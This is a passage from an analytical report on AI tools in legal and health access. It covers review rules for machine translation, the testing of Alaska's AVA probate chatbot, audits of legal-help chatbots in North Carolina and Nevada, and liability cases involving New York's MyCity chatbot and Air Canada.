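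None of this removes a hospital's duty to have critical translations reviewed. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* makes this point about the order and the July 2025 memo, which apply only to federal agencies. HHS is both a federal agency and an organisation covered by Section 1557. The Justice Department advises the Indian Health Service, which HHS runs, to do less in other languages and to use AI for what remains. But the July memo also instructs agencies to comply with the law, so the service must still have a translator review AI translations of critical texts.

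The indirect effects are harder to judge. A hospital manager who reads that the federal government wants English only may wrongly conclude that the translation rules no longer apply. The civil rights office could also give language complaints a low priority without changing the regulation.

### Is the requirement worth its cost?

When HHS proposed the rule in 2022, it acknowledged that machine translation had improved but justified the requirement by citing error rates too high for real use in all the studies it had reviewed, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Those studies predate the current language models. Later results are much better for Spanish, but those for Somali and Armenian are not good enough to show that HHS was wrong. The rule also assigns the check to someone who can read both texts.

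Youdelman and de Kervor explain that health organisations generally have to treat language services as an operating cost. Eighteen states reimburse some of these services through Medicaid and the related children's programme, but Medicare and most private insurers do not. Assuming for illustration that a translator costs $60 an hour and works at the speed of Brewster and colleagues' editors, reviewing a 75-word text costs about $7 and a 750-word packet about $70. These amounts are small compared with the cost of an emergency visit, but they add up over thousands of patients.

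Supporters reply that language services can save money. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a 2017 study in which easier access to interpreters reduced readmissions and saved an estimated $161,404 a month per hospital, after paying for the interpreters. The study concerned bedside interpreters, so it does not show that reviewing written translations would save money.

A more serious objection is that hospitals will translate less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital has 1,000 discharge sheets a month to translate and enough translators to review 600. The software makes a serious error in 5% of sheets, and review reduces this to 1%. If the hospital handed out everything unreviewed, 50 patients would get a faulty translation. If it follows the rule and translates only what it can review, 6 patients will get one. But the other 400 will get no translation, when 380 of them would have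 received a correct one without review and 20 a faulty one.

Some of those 400 will then use a free app at home and get an unreviewed translation anyway. The same regulation also limits hospitals' use of relatives as interpreters. Hospitals may rely on a child only in a brief emergency, and on an unqualified adult only in a brief emergency or when the patient has asked for it in private.

But the hospital still owes these patients meaningful access. It can use a phone interpreter, as Taira and colleagues recommend, and send the reviewed translation later. It can also get more sheets reviewed by using remote translators who work for several hospitals. If the law did not require a review, hospitals would have less reason to pay for these services.

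That reply is weaker for languages with very few qualified translators, the problem that Anyaegbuna and colleagues raised. HHS could extend its allowance for emergencies to these cases. A hospital could then hand out an unreviewed translation with the English page, a warning and a call from an interpreter, and have a translator check it within a day or two. But the software tends to make the most mistakes in the languages with the fewest translators. A hospital could also claim that no Somali translator was available when it had never tried to find one.

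## Alaska's probate chatbot and the decision to launch it

A translator can check a hospital discharge sheet before the patient gets it, but a chatbot answers too quickly for a lawyer to check each answer first. The organisation deploying the chatbot therefore has to judge in advance whether it will answer well enough. The Alaska Court System spent more than a year on that judgement before it launched the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property.

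Alaskans often live far from a courthouse clerk. Most of the state's 38 court locations are off the road system, according to Chief Justice Carney's *State of the Judiciary Address* (2026). The court already ran a free family law helpline, and its administrative director, Stacey Marz, wanted a cheap equivalent for probate (NBC News, *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly*, 2026). The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that advises courts, provided the first grant. LawDroid, a legal technology company founded by the lawyer Tom Martin, built the software.

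The partners expected to finish in three months. In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described AVA as in its final testing phase, but AVA did not launch for almost another year. Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant on the project, told NBC News that the extra time was "all because of the due diligence that was required to get it right". The State Justice Institute's *NCSC’s National Leadership on AI in the Courts Draws Major Media Attention* also presents the delay as a sign of the NCSC's high standards. The team did test AVA, but it evidently had not expected to need so much testing.

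### How AVA invented a law school

AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation. Court staff turned frequently asked questions from the court's own material into question-and-answer pairs, which lawyers checked. The model writes its answers from these pairs, and AVA can ask the user for details before answering. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* gives the example of a user who asks "Do I need to go to court?" and gets questions about the type of probate and the value of the estate.

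The developers told the model to use only the collection, but when testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. Souza said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used.

Retrieval adds passages to the model's input but does not remove what the model learned in training. The training data probably included many pages that advise people in other states to contact a law school. If the search finds no passage that answers the question well, the model may give similar advice instead. Instructing the model to use only the court's material makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

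The testers also found answers in which AVA had inferred incorrect legal principles. These errors are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. Many Alaskans know that their state has no law school, but few know the rules on inheritance. Cyberjustice Laboratory credits the checked collection with greatly reducing hallucinations, which is plausible, but a model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a correct page.

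Ordinary users also tested early versions of AVA, which offered condolences. They said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the developers took the condolences out. These users could judge AVA's manner themselves, but they needed the court's lawyers to tell them whether it had named the right form.

### From 100% accuracy to a lower aim

Marz normally launches new technology once it is basically usable and improves it later. She held AVA to a higher standard because people would act on its answers, and a wrong or incomplete one could harm them or the estate. "We need to be 100% accurate, and that's really difficult with this technology," she told NBC News.

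The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form someone needs to put a dead relative's car in their own name. According to Court Leader (2026), which produces a podcast for court managers, team members asked AVA each question, recorded the answer, and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then refined AVA's answers, and the team tested AVA again.

Reviewing the answers to all 91 questions took too long. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, said that people had to review the answers because so much depended on them. If a lawyer needed ten minutes to check each answer, one round would take about 15 hours, and every change to the software would require another round. The reviewers also had other jobs. In a second article, Runyon lists the court's team as the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys,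 and says such a project commonly takes about 30% of each member's time.

The team therefore cut the test to 16 questions. Sato told NBC News that the team chose some questions AVA had answered wrongly, some complicated ones, and some basic ones that users would probably ask often. Court Leader reports 15 questions, perhaps because "Which bills do I pay first?" and "Which creditors do I pay first?" are nearly the same.

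The long list, published as Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has 89 numbered questions, including several repeats. The questions cover many parts of Alaskan life, including fishing permits, shares in Alaska Native corporations and a homeless heir whom the family cannot find. Some are ungrammatical, as if typed in a hurry. Others test whether AVA recognises requests it should not handle, such as "My husband hits me" and "Can you represent me?"

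The short list that Court Leader published still includes a question about Native stock but none about fishing permits, where to file a case or domestic violence. The question that prompted the chatbot to mention a nonexistent law school is on neither list.

Marz had wanted AVA to hear about someone's situation and help them work out what they need, as the court's human facilitators do. By January 2026 the team had set that goal aside for the time being because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. "We're not confident that the bots can work in that fashion," Marz said, though she thought better models might change that.

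This was a reasonable way to apply fitness for purpose. The court now describes AVA as a source of legal information that cannot tell people what to do in their own cases. But users will still ask. One of the 16 test questions is about what to do when the user's brother seems to have pressured their mother into signing a will.

The court does not appear to have published AVA's scores or the score it had to reach. There is also no sign that the team put the same questions to its human facilitators or to a general-purpose chatbot. Facilitators make mistakes too, so their error rate would have been a more useful baseline than perfection. A general-purpose chatbot would also have been a useful baseline, because some people would use one if AVA didn't exist, and it may not know Alaska's rules. Court staff already see AI-written drafts at the counter, and *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026)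 describes new guidance to help staff respond. A court's chatbot needs to be better than a general-purpose one because people are likely to trust it more.

### What 16 correct answers can show

Suppose AVA answered all 16 questions correctly, and the court had drawn them at random from everything users will ask. If AVA gets a proportion *p* of all questions wrong, the chance that it answers all *n* random questions correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a perfect score is less likely when the error rate is higher.

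Statisticians commonly rule out any error rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time, which gives 95% confidence. The highest error rate left is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, so:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 16 questions, 0.05^(1/16) is about 0.829, and *p* is about 0.171. AVA could have a perfect score and still be wrong about 17% of the time. More questions give a tighter limit:

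| Random questions, all answered correctly | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% |
| 91 | 3.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If 1,000 people each asked AVA one question, a perfect score on 16 test questions would be compatible with up to about 170 wrong answers, and a perfect score on 91 with up to about 30. One mistake among the 16 would raise the highest error rate compatible with the score from 17% to 26%. No number of correct answers brings that rate down to zero, so this kind of test could never have shown that AVA was 100% accurate.

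These limits do not apply to the court's test, because the formula assumes randomly chosen questions and the team picked its own. The list probably has a larger share of difficult questions than real use does, which could make AVA look worse than it is. But LawDroid had refined AVA after seeing its answers, so the developers had already worked on the questions it got wrong, and AVA could do better on those than on new ones.

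The formula also assumes the questions are independent. AVA will probably get the questions about bills and creditors both right or both wrong, so together they provide little more evidence than one. AVA could also answer a question correctly today and incorrectly tomorrow, since a model can respond differently to the same words. Runyon lists inconsistent responses among the problems the team had to deal with.

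Real users may also ask harder questions than the testers did. Lou and Shin complained that experts had tidied up the questions in legal benchmarks. The court's test questions are less tidy, but nearly all are one or two sentences long. A user might write a paragraph about her stepfather, two wills and a house in another state, and mention only at the end that her mother died four years ago. The date matters because the court's options narrow after three years.

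A hand-picked list is still useful for finding faults. If AVA fails a question it used to pass, the team knows something has gone wrong. The list can also include rare questions where a mistake would be seriously harmful, which a small random sample might miss. Passing shows that AVA can handle the questions on the list, but not how often it will be wrong about others.

### What the warning asks of a grieving user

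After all this testing, the Alaska Court System still warns users on its FAQ page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, that AVA "uses artificial intelligence (AI) to answer your questions and may make mistakes". It asks them to "review the webpages to double check the answers AVA gives you". Each answer links to the pages that AVA relied on.

Suppose a woman's mother has died and left a truck worth $20,000, a boat and a snow machine worth $40,000 together, and $15,000 in the bank. She had no house and no debts. The daughter asks AVA whether she can collect the property without a court case.

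The answer is on the Alaska Court System's page *Getting Started*. She can use an affidavit, a sworn form, if at least 30 days have passed since the death, nobody has opened a probate case, and no land or building needs to go through probate. The vehicles must be worth no more than $100,000 and the other personal property no more than $50,000, after subtracting debts. Boats and snow machines do not count as vehicles. If they count as other personal property, as they probably do, that part of the estate comes to $55,000 and she cannot use the affidavit.

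Suppose AVA gives her both correct limits but leaves out the exception for boats and snow machines. She adds their value to the truck's, gets $60,000 for vehicles and $15,000 for everything else, and concludes that she qualifies. To discover the mistake, she would have to open the link, find the right answer among ten on a long page, and notice the sentence AVA omitted. She would have to do this soon after her mother's death, when the answer she already has looks complete.

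She is better off than the patient with the Vietnamese leaflet because she can at least read the source. But if the software has fetched the wrong page, checking the answer against that page may only confirm the mistake. A user who can reliably check AVA's answers could have managed with the court's pages alone, although AVA might help her find the right one faster. In the discussion Butler describes, Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation warned that AI tools can sound so clear and confident that people rely on them too much.

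The FAQ page also makes the stronger claim that AVA provides information only from the court's web pages. The team designed AVA to work that way, but it did not always do so in testing, as the law school example shows. A user who believes the claim has less reason to follow the advice to double-check.

The court tells people that they are using AI, and they have to read and agree to some information before asking their first question. They can also decline to use the chatbot and read the self-help pages instead. This gives them more choice than a patient has when a hospital gives her a translation without telling her that a machine produced it.

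Even if the warning protects the court legally, the user is the first to suffer from an error. Marz said courts should treat a flawed filing as an honest attempt and help the person correct it. That would help the daughter if she had sent in the wrong form, but it would do less for someone who had already paid the wrong creditor.

### After the launch

AVA went live in January 2026, according to *Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) from Court Leader and NACM, the national association of court managers. Someone has claimed online that the Alaska Court System later paused the chatbot, but the court's own page still offered it in May 2026, with no notice of a pause.

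The court cannot keep using the version it tested indefinitely, because AI companies replace their models and eventually withdraw the old ones. In early 2025 the team was comparing GPT-4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and companies have since released much stronger models. Martin told NBC News that he expected to check the chatbot regularly and update its instructions or model as new models came out.

A new model may well be an improvement. According to Cyberjustice Laboratory, Beagle+, a similar chatbot run by a legal education charity in British Columbia, went from 70% to 90% accuracy when its developers moved to a newer model. They reported 99% after improving the retrieval and having legal experts review conversations. But a model that is better on average can still make new mistakes, so the court has to test AVA again after each change.

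The set of 16 questions is small enough to repeat every time, but it could easily miss a decline in accuracy. If a new model doubled AVA's error rate from 3% to 6%, it would still answer all 16 random questions correctly 37% of the time. The old model would make at least one mistake in 39% of such tests, so one wrong answer would not show that the new model was worse.

AVA can also become less accurate even if its model doesn't change. Beagle+ collects changes from legal websites every night, whereas Alaska's staff built AVA's collection by hand. If the legislature raised the $50,000 limit and staff updated the web page but not the collection, AVA could keep giving the old figure.

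The court now has a record of what people really ask, which it lacked before the launch. It keeps transcripts to improve AVA and tells users that it may work with outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report. Auditors have already graded real sessions with legal-help chatbots in North Carolina and Nevada. In the second article, Runyon also advises courts to have people check samples of answers regularly and to concentrate on risky conversations.

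The court would learn much more from a modest random sample of AVA's answers than it can from its 16 questions. A lawyer who graded six randomly chosen answers a week, at ten minutes each, would spend an hour a week and cover 312 answers in a year. If all of them were correct, the court could say with 95% confidence that AVA's error rate was below 1%. If the model changed halfway through the year, only 156 of the answers would come from the new one, and the upper limit on its error rate would be about 2%.

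## Audits of legal-help chatbots in North Carolina and Nevada

Alaska's testers had to guess what people would ask AVA, but auditors of a chatbot already in use can read the actual questions and answers. Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, has led two such audits with his students. One covered LIA, the Legal Information Assistant on the website of Legal Aid of North Carolina, a nonprofit that gives free legal help in civil cases. The other covered a chatbot that Nevada's courts offer to people handling their own family or probate cases. When he released the North Carolina audit in September 2025, Porcaro wrote that, as far as he knew, it was one of the first of its kind in the field.

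### How Legal Aid judged LIA before the audit

LIA went live in July 2024 and answers questions on subjects such as eviction, child custody, domestic violence and public benefits. LawDroid, which also built AVA, developed it, and a private donor on an advisory board paid for it. Staff turned the website's self-help material into Word documents for the software to search, according to Legal Aid of North Carolina's *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025). Staff, clients and law students from Vanderbilt University tried early versions, and Legal Aid's own lawyers checked that the responses complied with regulations.

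Jeff Kelly, who chairs Legal Aid's board, later called the early LIA a "minimum viable product", a software term for a product just good enough to release to its first users. Alaska's court set a higher standard for AVA.

In the overview, Legal Aid describes LIA as a closed system that avoids hallucinations because it draws only on vetted documents. If the documents do not cover a question, LIA is supposed to reply "I don't know". This may not always work, since AVA had a similar design and still invented a law school. LIA evidently also draws on what its model learned in training, because it can interpret "I got go cort what i do" and comfort someone overwhelmed by a case.

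Legal Aid had two other sources of evidence. Users could rate each conversation from one to five stars, but LIA often earned high ratings for sympathetic replies to non-legal questions, and those ratings don't measure the accuracy of its legal information. Legal Aid also counted conversations. The overview, last updated in June 2025, gives a total of over 15,000, while Legal Aid of North Carolina later announced more than 50,000 for the first year, which ended a month after that update. Staff may have counted differently, or the first figure may have been out of date. The difference affects any estimate of harm. If 1% of conversations were harmful, there would be about 150 cases on one count and 500 on the other.

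### The North Carolina audit and LIA 2.0

For *Audit Report for Legal Information Assistant (LIA)* (2025), Porcaro and his class analysed data from user sessions in LIA's first six months. They gave Legal Aid feedback and recommendations, and Legal Aid let them publish the report so that other organisations could learn from it. The class first graded answers on a scale when it audited Nevada's chatbot (Duke Law, *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful*, 2026), so LIA has no score to compare with Nevada's.

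Porcaro has since described two problems with tools like LIA that a list of test questions can easily hide. Users tell jumbled, incomplete stories, which Lou and Shin also warned about. They also disclose sensitive information, even if the screen shows a notice that the tool only provides information, because people do that when they go to a legal aid organisation.

LIA's instructions add to the second problem. Legal Aid of North Carolina tells users that LIA cannot answer specific questions about their case, and has them click buttons such as "Understood" before they start. Further down the same page, it says that the more details they give, the better LIA can help. A tenant who follows that advice will describe her own landlord and lease, and will naturally take the reply as an answer about her case.

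Porcaro wants organisations to protect what users disclose from commercial parties and government subpoenas. But auditors need transcripts, and a legal aid office that deletes names to protect users cannot call a tenant if it later finds that the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline.

Legal Aid has since replaced LIA with LIA 2.0, which has a new architecture meant to be faster and more dependable, stronger data protection, better analytics, and a voice agent for people who would rather speak than type. Data protection was one of Porcaro's concerns, and the analytics could make another audit easier. Kelly credits the audit with helping to focus LIA's development, but Legal Aid did not mention the audit or give an accuracy figure in its launch announcement.

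These changes also make the audit a weaker guide to the chatbot people use now. By June 2025 Legal Aid had already switched LIA's model from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then rebuilt the system around that model. The voice agent should help people who struggle to read, but it introduces the speech recognition errors that also affect AI interpreters. Anyone auditing LIA 2.0 would have to check both whether the software recognized the question correctly and whether it answered correctly.

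### Nevada's 1,462 sessions

Nevada's court administration developed its chatbot with the Legal Aid Center of Southern Nevada and launched it in June 2024. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation and is on a self-help website that, according to the Supreme Court of Nevada, offers help with divorce, custody, guardianship and the termination of parental rights.

For almost two years, the courts promoted the chatbot by citing its reach. The state court administrator, Stocks (2025), wrote in *Legal Deserts* that it had served 2,800 users in more than 4,000 sessions by the end of September 2024. She took the average session length, one minute and 47 seconds, as a sign of the support's value. But people who gave up after two useless answers would also have short sessions. Nevada's chief justice, Herndon (2025), emphasised in *Technology and Justice* that the chatbot works in more than 50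 languages. Neither reported how often its answers were right.

In spring 2026, *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) reported how the class, working with the court administration, rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. The top grade, "helpful and actionable", went to correct answers that included a next step the user could take. The bottom grade, "harmful", went to incorrect or misleading answers that might hurt a user who followed them. About 46% of the answers got the top grade and 1% got the bottom one.

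That is roughly 670 sessions in the top grade and 15 in the bottom one, with about 53%, or some 775 sessions, in the three grades between. Given how the class defined the top and bottom grades, the middle three must include both correct answers that offered no next step and wrong answers that were unlikely to hurt anyone. So the 46% doesn't measure the chatbot's accuracy, which could be much higher. It would be unfair to compare the 46% with the 99% accuracy that the developers of Beagle+ reported in British Columbia.

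The 1% figure is also uncertain. If the sessions were a random sample of all the chatbot's work, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.7%. Grading mistakes could matter even more, because the harmful grade is so rare. Suppose that 15 answers were harmful and the graders recognised 12 of them. If they also wrongly marked 1% of the other 1,447 answers as harmful, they would report 26 harmful answers, about 14 of them by mistake. An auditor can reduce this problem with little extra work by having a second person grade every answer that anyone marked as harmful, and asking a family lawyer to settle disagreements. Finding the three harmful answers that the graders missed is harder, because someone would have to reread all the remaining answers.

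### What a grader cannot see

Suppose a father in Reno asks a chatbot whether he has to reply to custody papers before the hearing, and it tells him he can explain his side to the judge at the hearing. He files nothing, and the court decides custody without hearing from him. Another user relies on a wrong filing fee and has to make a second trip to the courthouse. Both wrong answers did harm, so each could count as one of the 15, although the father may lose months with his child and the other user lost a morning.

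If people still use the chatbot about as much as they did in its first four months, it handles about 12,000 sessions a year. One percent of those is 120 sessions, and the court probably wouldn't hear about most of them.

The class graded answers by what might happen if a user followed them, because the transcripts don't show what users did afterward. Some of the 15 probably asked a clerk or a friend and came to no harm. Answers with the top grade may have hurt other users. A woman whose husband has threatened her into agreeing to a joint divorce might ask how to file for one without mentioning the threats, and get a correct reply with the right form. A grader who sees only the question and the reply would reasonably call that reply helpful and actionable.

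A user's location can lead to a similar mistake. Stocks was pleased that people in Los Angeles and Sacramento were using the chatbot, and saw this as breaking down geographical barriers. Some of them may have had cases in Nevada, but a Californian who found the chatbot through a search engine could get a correct answer about Nevada law and use it in a California court. Nobody reading the transcript would know about the mistake unless the user had mentioned where the case was.

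An accurate answer can also fail someone in danger. The class recommended that Nevada's chatbot get better at detecting high-risk situations and offer more specific help, such as suggesting a call to 911 or child protective services. If a mother writes that her son came back from his father's house with bruises, an accurate explanation of how to change a custody order is a poor response. But it contains nothing incorrect, and graders could disagree about whether it was misleading. The 1% figure may therefore leave out some of the most serious failures.

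### Who weighs the people helped against the people harmed

Porcaro did not tell Nevada's courts whether 1% was acceptable. Speaking to Duke Law about such tools in general, he doubted that anyone had yet found the right balance between their benefits and harms. He sees the auditors' job as giving the court or charity enough detail to decide for itself. This is sensible, since his students are not accountable to the people of Nevada, but it also leaves the decision to the organisation that built the chatbot and praised it in public.

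The court could start with the ratio of helpful to harmful answers, which was about 45 to 1. If the court ignores the middle grades, the chatbot does more good than harm overall as long as the average harmful answer does less than 45 times as much harm as the average helpful answer does good. The chatbot clearly fails this test if a helpful answer saves an hour of searching and a harmful one causes a parent to lose custody. But many of the harmful answers will have led to smaller losses or none, and some of the helpful ones may have saved a parent from missing a deadline. The court can take the two counts from the audit, but it has to estimate the average harm and benefit itself.

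Adding up gains and losses also ignores who gets them. The 670 people who got a helpful answer can't compensate the 15 others who got a harmful one. A court has particular reason to worry about this, because it may later rule against someone who followed its own chatbot's advice.

The court could also keep the chatbot but send its riskiest sessions to a person. Suppose it had done this with the 100 riskiest, which would otherwise have included 40 helpful answers and 10 harmful ones. The chatbot would then have given about 630 helpful answers and 5 harmful ones, or 126 helpful answers for each harmful one. LIA's "I don't know" rule is a cruder version of the same choice. Legal Aid accepts that the rule may frustrate people who want more detailed guidance. The rule can also leave someone with no help at all, so a low harm rate is only good news if people who are refused an answer can get help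 elsewhere.

In North Carolina, the people who bear the risk have had some say through Legal Aid's Client Council, which contributed ideas for LIA, tested it and gave feedback. The council could also consider how many people LIA would have to help to justify one person losing her home because of it, a question Porcaro leaves to his partners. Tenants who have faced eviction may set that number higher or lower than the staff who built the chatbot would.

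### The comparison with other help

Supporters of legal chatbots usually point out that people have few other sources of legal help. In North Carolina, a freeze has also held up money from a programme that funds legal aid with the interest on lawyers' client accounts. WFAE (2026), a public radio station, reported that the freeze would end on 30 June but that the programme's director expected several more months of delay. If legal aid offices can help fewer people in the meantime, more tenants may have only LIA to turn to.

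People without help can also lose their homes, and some of the 15 would have missed the same deadline without the chatbot, so it would be wrong to blame it for every bad outcome among them. A fair estimate of the harm would require knowing how many people acted differently because of the wrong answer.

But not every user would otherwise have had "none". Legal Aid promotes LIA during intake sessions, and its legal staff use it while helping clients, so those people had already reached a human being. Porcaro himself rejects the choice between AI and nothing, and says the question is how a tool compares with "all the other information or tech interventions you could use".

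Nevada's courts already run one such alternative on the same website. A guided interview asks a fixed series of questions, then produces a completed form or tells the user whether she is eligible for a procedure. Herndon reports that people finished more than 10,500 of these interviews between January and October 2025, most often about name changes and eligibility for divorce. An interview follows rules that people wrote, so it cannot invent a procedure, though the rules may contain mistakes. It doesn't help someone whose problem its designers did not foresee or who doesn't know which interview she needs. The courts could therefore use the chatbot mainly to direct people to the right interview, and let it answer questions only when no interview covers the problem.

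General-purpose chatbots are another alternative. For *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, the advocacy group Georgia Appleseed asked several of them about parents' problems with schools. The chatbots rarely cited Georgia statutes or mentioned local legal aid, and one missed a state law on how a foster parent could enrol his child in a new school. None consistently told parents to seek legal help, which the group's attorney considered part of every correct answer. Georgia Appleseed provides that kind of help itself, and it did not test a chatbot built by a court or charity. Still, LIA and Nevada's chatbot are supposed to add local law and local referrals, so they have a good chance of doing better than general-purpose chatbots.

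Nobody can tell from the Nevada audit alone whether the chatbot is better than any of these. To find out, the class could give the same 1,462 questions to a general-purpose chatbot and to the staff of a self-help centre, mix up the answers and grade them all on the same scale. If the staff gave harmful answers 2% of the time, Nevada's 1% would look good, at least for people who could otherwise have reached the staff. If the staff's rate were 0.2%, the court would have a strong reason to send them risky questions. NCSC's *Responsible by design*, a training session for courts with Porcaro on the panel, similarly aims to teach courts to set an acceptable error rate by considering the tool's use, its audience and how often people make mistakes at the same task.

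Even that test would only compare answers. To learn what happened to users, a court would have to follow up, for example by checking whether they filed the right form on time more often than similar people who did not use the chatbot.

### What it costs to find out

Funders and partners put enormous pressure on the people who run legal information websites to "do AI", according to *Validating AI Through Evaluation* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026). Checking the quality of the resulting tools remains difficult, especially if clients will use them directly. Porcaro's class also helped Scale Justice, a nonprofit formerly called Pro Bono Net, set out what it takes to scope and build a generative AI tool on a statewide legal information site.

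Much of this work has little to do with AI. Before anyone can test an answer, someone has to decide which problems the chatbot will cover, correct the web pages it will draw on, and establish what a right answer would be. According to the NCSC session, the true cost of such a tool includes content, testing, staff and contractors as well as technology. Porcaro complains that organisations under pressure to "do something with AI" can skip asking what a good version would look like and how they would know.

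Reading sessions after the launch also takes a lot of time. If a grader needed five minutes for each of Nevada's 1,462 sessions, one reading would take about 122 hours, and two independent readings would take 244 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. If an eviction case takes a legal aid lawyer ten hours, the lawyer could defend 24 tenants in the same time. A charity short of money will find such an audit hard to justify, but without one it wouldn't know whether the chatbot was causing other tenants to lose their homes.

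An organisation can save time by grading every session that mentions violence, children or a court date, and only a random sample of the rest. It needs the random sample because a frightened user may not use any of those words. Grading five hundred sessions at the same speed would take about 42 hours. Language models could do a first round of grading, but a model may mark the chatbot's plausible mistakes as correct, so people would have to check a sample of its grades.

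Universities currently do much of this work. Duke Law's *AI Audits and Access to Justice Practicum* invites courts, legal aid providers, government funders and nonprofits to propose projects, including tests of tools that have not launched. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes five student teams at Stanford that designed, built and evaluated prototypes with three legal aid groups over two academic quarters. Classes like these can reach only a few organisations a year, and they run on an academic timetable. LIA's first users asked their questions in the summer of 2024, but the class did not audit the answers until the following spring, long after a tenant facing eviction would have had to act on hers.

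## Who is liable for a wrong answer: MyCity, Air Canada and DoNotPay

An audit can measure how often a court's or charity's chatbot is wrong, but someone who acted on a wrong answer needs a law that makes somebody pay compensation. Which law applies depends on who ran the chatbot and what they promised. New York City kept its MyCity chatbot online for almost two years after reporters showed that it misstated the law. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for one wrong answer. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", faced legal action over its advertising.

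### New York's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. When two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in March 2024, it answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal, and so is the third except in rare cases. The chatbot also could not correctly state the minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

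A few days later, the Associated Press got more wrong answers from the chatbot, which suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites in it (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*).

A restaurant owner would probably doubt the answer about the cheese. But the answer about tips sounds ordinary, and an owner who followed it would take money from waiters who had never used the chatbot or seen its warnings. Mistakes by AVA and LIA mostly harm their users, while much of the harm from MyCity's mistakes would fall on workers and tenants.

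Adams acknowledged that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, arguing that this is how people always fix the faults in new technology. His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service. Real users do find faults that testers miss, but the city could have caught those faults in a small trial in which staff reviewed the answers, without keeping a chatbot with known errors open to every business owner.

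The city did change its original warning that the chatbot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new warning called the chatbot "a beta product", asked users to double-check answers through the links provided, and told them not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

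Earlier that March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel. "That can't happen to government," he said, because a government could not risk losing people's trust even once. Unlike airlines, public bodies often have legal protections against negligence claims, so a shopkeeper fined for following MyCity's advice could not be sure the city would have to pay. None of the reports on MyCity mentions a lawsuit over one of its answers.

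The city later improved some answers and apparently limited the questions that the chatbot would take. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the reporters' work and suggested the cut. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". It closed because of political embarrassment and a tight budget, not because a court or regulator intervened, and this took 22 months. Mamdani has not kept AI out of city government, as City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July.

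### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, and applied within a week. But the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page where Air Canada said it would not consider requests after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

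Moffatt had no lawyer and took the claim to a tribunal in British Columbia that decides small disputes, mostly online. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant has to prove five things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
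3. The defendant made it negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

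Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fares, including taxes and fees. Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88, which came to $812.02 with interest and the tribunal's fees.

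Lawyers often cite the case as a warning to companies, but its reach is narrow. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis when he circulated it to colleagues (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada also defended itself badly, offering no evidence about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it never showed the tribunal. Rivers based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, so his reasoning does not settle whether a court or charity owes the same duty to people who use its chatbot for free.

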